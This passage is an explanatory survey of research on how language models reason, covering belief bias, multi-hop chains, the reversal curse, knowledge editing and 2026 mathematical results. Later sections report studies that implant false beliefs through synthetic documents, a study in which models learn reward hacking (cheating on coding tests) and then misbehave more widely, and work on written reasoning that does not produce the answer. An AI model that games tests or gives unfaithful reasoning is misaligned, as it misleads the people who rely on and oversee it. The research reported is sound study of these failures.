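The gap for the Qwen model is surprising because developers trained it to reason before answering, but belief bias probably isn't the cause. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues generally counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Based on their totals, 58 of the 78 "conflict" arguments were valid, but only 18 of the 82 others were. A model that labeled every argument invalid, regardless of content, would therefore score 26% on the conflict arguments and 78% on the others.

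Qwen's errors look like a milder version of this. It accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it had rejected valid arguments at that rate regardless of their content, it would have scored about 87% and 57%, which almost exactly matches its actual results. For Llama 3.3, the same calculation accounts for about 23 points of a 32-point gap, so some belief bias probably remains. The best models made almost no errors of either kind.

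Asking the models to think step by step had no clear effect on accuracy. This is a poor test of written reasoning, though, because the same prompt told them to reply with exactly one word.

### Familiar names in longer texts

Familiarity may still matter even when models score almost perfectly on short syllogisms. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers but the same logic. For example, if the injured and the dead added up to fourteen casualties in the original, the new figures also had to add up to the new total.

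All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors.

When the models got a changed reasoning question wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1% to 3% of the time, so they were not just reciting what they remembered. Familiarity seems to make a text easier to reason about in some other way. Tighidet and colleagues did not identify how, but invented names might be harder to keep apart.

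Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy but didn't close this gap. The version of OLMo 3 7B that writes out its reasoning beat the version that doesn't by 15 points on reasoning questions about real texts and by 12.6 points on those about invented texts. Setting OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reason for longer didn't close the gap either, and the model was slightly less accurate at the highest setting than at the middle one.

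Accuracy was often lowest when about half the names and numbers in a text were real and half invented. This fits the earlier result that well-known names in unfamiliar statements caused more trouble than obscure ones. Training data contains many facts about famous people that could contradict the text, but none about invented people.

Intuition can interfere in a similar way. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of policies, including a well-known experiment in which daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, after which more parents came late. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. In general, a chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17, but by less than 5 when the truth was counter-intuitive. The paper suggests that the first written step often starts from the same wrong intuition, and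 that later steps only partly correct it.

Models from 2026 also have trouble with openly false premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them open-ended "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect, and all six did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These questions require judgement about causes, so an answer can be poor without containing an invalid deduction.

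### Choosing the right premises

A prompt often contains more facts than the answer needs. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B pairs of premises about made-up things, for example that A is a species in the genus B, and that the genus B belongs to the family C. When it had to answer immediately, without written steps, the model could usually name A's family. When they added a second pair about an unrelated species, the probability it assigned to the right family fell by half. The model was in effect choosing at random between the two families in the prompt, although the prompt still contained every premise it needed.

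To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on prompts with five such chains, using symbols instead of words. For the first few hundred training steps, the network picked at random among the five possible endings. It had learned to find them with a crude rule that excluded any entity appearing both as the end of one premise and the start of another. Bridge entities appear in both roles, but a final answer appears only once.

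After about 800 steps, accuracy shot up to nearly 100%. The network had learned to follow the chain:

1. The first layer attaches to each item the item that came before it.
2. The second layer finds the item that follows the subject of the question, which is the bridge entity.
3. The third layer finds the item that follows the bridge entity, which is the answer.

This method uses one layer per hop, plus one to prepare, so a chain of $k$ hops needs $k+1$ layers. This is another reason written steps help, since each new token lets the model run through all its layers again.

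Llama 2 seemed to be stuck at guessing, but after fine-tuning on just 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it usually chose correctly even among five chains. Newer models rarely need this fine-tuning for simple lookups. GPT-6 Astra followed chains of up to ten hops without an error, probably with the facts supplied in the prompt.

Distractors that resemble real evidence are harder to ignore. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, started from questions that take two to four steps to answer from a set of paragraphs. They replaced the answer to every step with an invented one and rewrote the paragraphs to match. Then they added false trails, each of which left the correct chain at a different step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59% with the original paragraphs, 51% with the rewritten ones and 48% with the false trails as well. (Another table in the paper gives the last figure as 44%.)

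The drops in score are more informative than the scores themselves, because the test marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the expected one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 44% on two-step questions to 31% on four-step ones, but the longer questions also had more false trails, so length alone may not be the cause. All ten models were from 2025 or earlier.

### How long can a chain get?

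Even with the right premises and valid steps, a model has many chances to make a mistake in a long chain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how soon models make mistakes on a task that requires no planning and no stored knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. They named one word at a time, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

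All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made at least one mistake by the fifteenth step in more than half its attempts. The models' error rate also rose as the task went on.

One cause was the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues put a chosen share of wrong totals into the conversation history, then measured accuracy at step 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. Llama 3 8B similarly relied less on the facts after reading false sentences, though here the errors appear in the model's own earlier answers.

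Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be partly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier answers also helped models that don't reason in writing.

In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single reply. Without written steps, even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six. Reasoning models got much further. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the longest chain that a model completes with probability $s$ is

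$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the chain ten times as long. Using this formula in reverse gives a rough error rate for each model in the test, which required 80% accuracy:

| Model | Longest sum | Implied error rate |
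|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 numbers | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 numbers | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 numbers | 1 in 540 |

These are 2025 models, and a sum is an unusually easy chain of steps because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. In most arguments, each step depends on the one before.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

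In June 2025, a public argument began over whether failures on long tasks reveal a failure to reason. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 moves for five discs and 255 for eight.

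Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time but began to fail at around eight discs. With enough discs, every model in the test scored close to zero. Near this limit, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps and not just finding them.

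*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the results reflected limits on output length and puzzles that had no solution. Neither explains all the results, because a list of 255 moves fits easily within the 64,000 tokens the models could use, and Claude also failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution.

Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures, which is that the models had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small error rate per move can make accuracy seem to collapse suddenly. If a model got one move in 500 wrong, it would solve 94% of five-disc puzzles, 60% of eight-disc puzzles and 13% of ten-disc puzzles.

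A constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude went wrong after about four moves in the river crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data contained few examples of that puzzle beyond the smallest sizes. If so, the model carried out steps more reliably when they resembled ones it had seen, which is closer to guessing from similar cases than to applying a rule.

Models also showed this weakness on more realistic problems. *LongCoT* is a set of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can solve each step on its own, but a full solution can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the test came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

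### Right answers from the wrong steps

Models can take shortcuts even when the prompt contains all the facts. In an example from Yun and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Hancock County" when asked which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. But when asked where he was born, it answered that the question was unanswerable. The model had apparently picked out a county from the text without using the fact about where he was born.

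Written reasoning can also include a lot of wrong work and still reach a correct answer. Shojaee and colleagues checked each solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about puzzles. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late.

It is harder to tell whether the written steps produced the answer, and accuracy scores can't show this. A model may go straight from question to answer inside the network, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found for directors' birth years, and then write a convincing derivation that played no part in producing the answer.

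One way to test whether a model's written steps lead to its answer is to change the steps and see what happens to the answer. *RFEval* (2026) does this by inserting confidently worded but faulty reasoning that stops just before the conclusion. The reasoning might overlook a crucial fact or confuse two similar events. A model that identifies and corrects the fault is using its written steps. If it continues without comment and still gives the right answer, something other than the written steps must have produced that answer.

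Such unfaithful reasoning may be harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true. If the written premises are true and each step is valid, the conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. But the steps can mislead people who use them to judge how reliable the model's other answers are, because a model that guesses correctly and then writes a valid derivation may guess wrongly next time.

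### Checking the premises and the steps

Retrieval helps by supplying premises. Without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 answered under a third of the January 2026 two-hop questions correctly, but it answered all of them correctly once the prompt contained the facts. This is the best case, because those facts were correct and included the ones needed to answer. In ordinary use, a search may return a page with false information. Even an accurate page may not override what the model learned in training, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight-point drop on rewritten paragraphs suggests.

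Proof checkers help with the steps. A language model translates each sentence into logical notation, and a separate program called a theorem prover works out whether the conclusion follows. For the argument about whales, the translation would be

$$\forall x\,(\text{Mammal}(x) \to \text{Walks}(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\text{Whale}(x) \to \text{Mammal}(x)) \;\vdash\; \forall x\,(\text{Whale}(x) \to \text{Walks}(x)).$$

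The prover treats "Whale" and "Walks" as arbitrary labels, so a surprising conclusion doesn't affect the proof. But the prover can't detect that the first premise is false. The language model can also make a mistake in the translation, and what it learned in training could affect that step.

A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, tested such systems on syllogisms. It penalised belief bias by dividing each system's accuracy by $1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})$, where CE is the size of the bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that paired small models (4 billion parameters) with a prover. It reached about 95% accuracy on most of the subtasks, with relatively little bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in which language models vote on each syllogism and a formal solver decides only when the vote is three to two. The solver runs less often this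 way, but it can't correct an error that four or five of the voters share.

Models are less reliable at checking themselves. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify each running total before moving on, and this only partly stopped old errors from causing new ones. Taking a majority vote over several attempts let the models complete only slightly longer sums. For a task like theirs, a few lines of code would add the numbers without errors, and a model that can run that code only has to give it the right numbers.

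## When a model is taught a new fact, does it draw the consequences?

A model can use a fact in its prompt fairly flexibly, because the fact is available on every forward pass. Training instead puts a fact into the weights, and the experiments with invented people showed that a model can recall two such facts and still not combine them. Some conclusions follow from a single fact. For example, if Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington.

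### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models draw this conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, each in 30 wordings. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be turned around. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered newly worded questions about the first two groups:

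| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model that scored zero had not even partly learned the reversal. After training on statements that put the name before the description, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Neither changing the model size nor using a dataset more than ten times as large helped. But when the prompt contained the statement, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96% of the time.

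Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, because the test used only those parents and because GPT-4's developer may have trained it not to reveal information about private people. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

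*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". All cats are mammals, for example, but not all mammals are cats. A model that learned to reverse every statement would draw the valid conclusions it used to miss, but it would also draw false ones.

### A failure of systematic thought?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the result as confirming Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks. They argued that anyone who can understand how *a* relates to *b* should also be able to understand how *b* relates to *a*. Marcus calls the memory of language models "pointillistic", because their answers depend on the exact wording of the question and on what the training data happened to contain.

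A model that can reverse a statement in its prompt must have learned the rule in some form, which complicates this reading. Marcus replies that a model shouldn't need the fact in its prompt. That seems a fair description of the problem, since the model can apply the rule while answering a question, but training on a fact doesn't apply the rule to it.

Models can also fail to use new information when it is given in the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that even leading reasoning models could not reliably use novel patterns that appeared only in the prompt (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*).

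### Why training works in one direction

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the algorithm adjusts the weights so that her name makes the film more probable. At no point does it reward the model for getting from the film to her name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, turned this idea into a proof for a one-layer network. For a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, their network gives each possible answer $y$ the score

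$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r}),$$

where $W_{y,s}$ is the strength of the link from $s$ to $y$. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob. The link from Bob to Alice ends up exactly as strong as the links from Bob to all the other wives in the data, so the network can't tell which of them is his.

Ma and colleagues also proved that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data solves the problem in this network, even though these sentences don't state who is married to whom. Training tends toward the simplest weights that fit the data, and the simplest weights that fit both kinds of sentence also link Bob back to Alice. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband". In a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, a similar method raised accuracy on reversals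 from near zero to 50%.

Most other remedies train the model on the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) studied methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Accuracy on reversals was near zero with ordinary training and between 17% and 100% with these methods, depending on the method and the dataset.

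When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell back to 0%. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, and a simple probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The model therefore seems to have stored the reverse as a second fact, which lets it answer correctly without learning to infer the answer. Johnston and colleagues similarly found that small models store a fact twice to use it in both positions of a two-hop question.

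A more general remedy uses the model's ability to reason about its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the invented celebrities and asked it to choose the right name from four. After ordinary fine-tuning it scored near zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had come last in its training sentences. With the whole training set in the prompt, it was almost perfect. The team then had a model write out inferences from the training data, added these to the data and fine-tuned again. This worked about as well as putting the training set in the prompt, but it would also train the model on any mistaken inferences.

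Lampinen and colleagues found one case where ordinary fine-tuning produced some reversals. They built a network of facts modelled on real categories but written with nonsense words. If the words were real, a model that had learned "birds include eagles" might accept "eagles are a type of bird" because it had also learned that eagles have wings. The model may therefore have guessed the true conclusion from related facts without reversing the original statement.

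### Editing one fact at a time

Researchers first studied the consequences of new facts mainly through knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods locate the weights that matter most for a fact and alter them so that the model says, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. Early tests mostly checked whether the model gave the edited fact itself. In 2023, researchers began using two sets of questions, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, to test whether it also gave the other facts that should follow.

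*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six criteria in RippleEdits. Suppose that someone edits a model to add that Clara is Anna's sister. The criteria then require roughly the following:

- **Logical generalization:** Anna is Clara's sister.
- **Compositionality I:** Anna's sister was born wherever Clara was born.
- **Compositionality II:** if Ben is married to Anna, then Clara is the sister of Ben's wife.
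- **Subject aliasing:** the edit still works if the question uses Anna's stage name.
- **Preservation:** Anna's other sister, Dora, is still her sister.
- **Relation specificity:** Anna's birthday hasn't changed.

MQuAKE focuses on multi-hop questions whose answers should change after an edit. A model can answer correctly when asked directly about the edited fact and still fail these questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit can change a fact in one direction but leave the reverse unchanged.

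An edit can also change facts it was not meant to change. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes changes to other facts about the same person or thing from changes to seemingly unrelated facts that have similar internal vectors. The second kind is harder to catch, because a tester who has edited a fact about Anna's family has no obvious reason to check facts about volcanoes.

### How deeply does a model absorb a false fact?

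Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a more demanding test, which they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, in four categories:

- egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law;
- subtle ones, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane;
- false events from before the model's training data ends;
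- false events from after it ends, which nothing in the training data contradicts.

They compared three ways to implant each fact. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. These were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

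They then tested whether the model used the fact when reasoning about distantly related questions, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true claims. For example, for the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out.

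Prompts and documents both led the model to use most of the facts in such tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others. The test was hard for AlphaEdit because such methods work on single links, like the one between France and its capital, and the team had to break each story into many such links.

Only the beliefs from documents held up well under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, but models trained on documents usually held firm and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting Qwen3-32B think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't make it more likely to reject the false fact, and it changed its position partway through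 in at most 10% of cases.

Egregious facts were the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to a false fact explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly the trained model believed it. A warning that the documents were false weakened belief only in egregious facts, and replacing the documents' invented experts with real ones made no difference.

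An ordinary truth probe, which reads the model's internal activations, classified most falsehoods implanted through prompts and documents as true, again except the egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model, using implanted falsehoods as examples of false statements, and tested it on implanted falsehoods it had not seen. It classified most of them as false, but missed every event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The probe may have partly detected the style of the documents, which used words of surprise unusually often.

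These results are weaker evidence of inference than they seem. Each set of documents was based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the model may have read some of the answers it was supposed to infer. When the team replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of that description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. It probably did not read an estimate of every bakery's repair bills, but it seems to have learned to use the fact by seeing it applied in many settings.

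### What later experiments found

Two follow-ups from 2026 tested the limits of these methods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt. They then put new facts in the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. This rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts, and to 86% with 10,000. The original model often followed the facts too, but said that they were in the prompt, so the 9% understates how often it used them. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

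Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case in which a model did not draw an expected consequence from what it was taught. Models that learn reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task, can begin to misbehave in other ways. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. If it had fully absorbed the idea, learning to cheat on coding tests should not have made it misbehave more generally. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

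Adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour. When documents tied reward hacking to new ethical stances, models that learned to cheat also adopted those stances, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create an association more predictably than override one. This resembles the difference between plausible and egregious facts, although here the model showed every outward sign of accepting the claim.

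### Patterns that no document states

Models can also draw conclusions that are much less obvious than a reversal. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but this wasn't in any of the documents. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added noise so that the model couldn't match a distance it had memorised.

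When asked directly which city the number stood for, the model gave the right name without a chain of thought 56% of the time. It gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. In another task, the model was shown only individual input-output pairs from functions with random names, but it could often write out a function's definition, such as $x + 14$.

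A third task used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues used the probabilities that the trained GPT-3.5 models gave to each answer to identify which coin each model had seen, and they were right for 22 of 24 models. However, the models were far from reliable, and they did poorly in absolute terms when the data mixed two functions without naming either.

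Prompting was no longer better than fine-tuning in these tasks. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and no chain of thought than it did after fine-tuning.

Later experiments showed that models can pick up patterns in their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two from 2025. In one, models trained on insecure code, without any description of it, could say that the code they write is insecure. In the other, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from the 19th century. The first conclusion is true, but the second is a guess, one of many that would explain the training data.

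### Why a rule can be easier than a reversal

A model can work out that City 50337 is Paris but not who directed *A Journey Through Time*, probably because training rewards only the first inference. Making the internal vector for "City 50337" more like the one for "Paris" improves the model's predictions of thousands of distances. The model can then use what it had already learned about Paris to answer questions about food and countries, which begin with "City 50337" just as the training statements did. Learning to name Daphne Barrington when given the film's title would not have improved any prediction in training.

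It also matters whether a fact follows a rule. GPT-3.5 learned to work out a function's input from its output, although it had only seen the input given first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it avoided the reversal curse because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert them. Once it has learned that a function adds 14, it can work out that 20 came from 6. Nothing about Daphne Barrington's film reveals her name, so the model needs a stored link from the film to the name. This explanation is incomplete, because the models could also, to some extent, give the random name assigned to a function.

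### When the consequences are false

False facts spread through a model's answers by the same process as true ones. The model that learned the wrong law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on falsehoods can also do less visible damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

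A model can also learn a bad inference from true premises. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught five models where invented people lived and, for a fifth of those people, what language they spoke. The models then inferred that other people living in Paris speak French. When the team replaced spoken languages with programming languages, the models made the same kind of inference, for example that a new person codes in Java because others in the same place do.

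Each group had five possible conclusions, and the team measured how high the one that fitted the training pattern ranked among the model's answers. A score of 0 means that it always came first. A model that picked among the five at random would average about 2. These are the results for four of the five pairings:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Sport and music |
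|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the real pairing almost perfectly. Gemma learned the false city pairing nearly as well, but Qwen and Mistral did no better than chance on it. Only four people per group had both facts in the training data, so a model can learn a rule from a few coincidences. The training data supported the real and false pairings equally, so the models probably learned the real one better because of what they already knew about cities and languages.

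## Can models reach true conclusions that nobody had written down?

When GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, the researchers who had made up the number already knew the answer. Reaching a conclusion that nobody has reached before is a harder test, because no training document can contain it. AI systems did this repeatedly in 2026, mostly in mathematics. Whether this refutes the view that models only interpolate depends on what its defenders say models can't do.

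### The sceptical case

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, separates two things that people call reasoning. One is retrieving a stored procedure. Anyone who has learned how to solve $ax + b = c$ can solve $3x + 5 = 2$ by repeating the same steps with new numbers. The other is assembling a new procedure. Someone who knew only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide would have to do this to find $x$.

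Chollet argued that language models only retrieve procedures learned in training. In his view, training fits smooth functions to many examples of each procedure, so a model can fill in between the examples and even blend neighbouring procedures. It can therefore handle cases close to its training data, but not truly new ones. This reliance on filling in is also why models need so many examples. He pointed out that models trained on millions of sums still got only about 70% of new ones right. That evidence is out of date, since GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in one reply, but his argument doesn't depend on addition. He did allow that a model could contribute to real reasoning as part of a search process that builds and tests new programs.

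Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a different objection, based on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case and is the only one of the three that guarantees truth. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, such as overnight rain to explain a wet lawn. Zahavy grants that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces new premises.

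Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's law of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might catch the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. But Zahavy thinks a model could not have supplied the assumptions, because it has no physical experience.

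This shows how Einstein reached the idea, but it doesn't show that his way was the only one. Training text also contains many descriptions of falling. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see what it produces.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) are sceptical for a different reason. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that models readily generate plausible explanations but can't test them against reality unless someone connects them to another system. If they are right, adding a good enough test should lead to discoveries, but on Zahavy's view it should help only with problems whose premises people have already supplied.

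### Fish oil and cold fingers

Some true conclusions can be drawn entirely from facts already in print. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described the classic case in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. One set of medical papers reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and its platelets unusually sticky. Another set reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no paper suggesting that fish oil might help with Raynaud's.

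Swanson proposed the link without doing any medical experiments. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in people whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

This looks like a two-hop question with blood thickness as the bridge entity, but the inference isn't logically valid. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, and some drugs suppress them, so the same reasoning suggests that these drugs should save lives. In a large trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Both premises were true and the conclusion was false, so a link of this kind is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

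There are also far too many possible links to test. For example, 10,000 medical topics form about 50 million pairs. A program can easily list them, so a model would have to contribute by picking out the few worth a trial.

### A network problem and a missing subspace

In mathematics, a proof can establish a conclusion without an experiment. Suppose a power company knows the cost of every possible line between towns and wants the cheapest set of lines that connects all the towns. Computer scientists call this set a minimum spanning tree. They had long wanted an algorithm that finds it in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of possible lines, $m$.

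Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* recounts how researchers had come very close. A 1995 algorithm takes linear time on average, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm, from 2000, makes no random choices and takes on the order of $m\,\alpha(m,n)$ steps, where $n$ is the number of towns. The factor $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Nobody had managed to remove it, though doing so would make no practical difference.

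On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

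Astra could draw on a century of published methods, including merging towns in rounds, discarding lines that can't be part of the answer, and Chazelle's technique of saving time by allowing a limited number of sorting errors. The result also shows how fast one of those older methods is. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that no other method that compares costs without random choices could be more than a constant factor faster, but they couldn't say how fast their own algorithm was. Since a linear-time method exists, theirs must take linear time too, which nobody had been able to derive in the 24 years since they published it.

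The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. Spinning a globe moves most of its points but leaves the axis where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* explains that the difficulty begins when a space has infinitely many dimensions. For a complex Hilbert space $H$, in which each vector can be an endless list of numbers, the question was whether every bounded linear operator $T$ has a closed subspace $M$ such that

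$$T(M) \subseteq M, \qquad M \neq \{0\}, \qquad M \neq H.$$

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page proof, signed by Claude, that gives a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem. The proof constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

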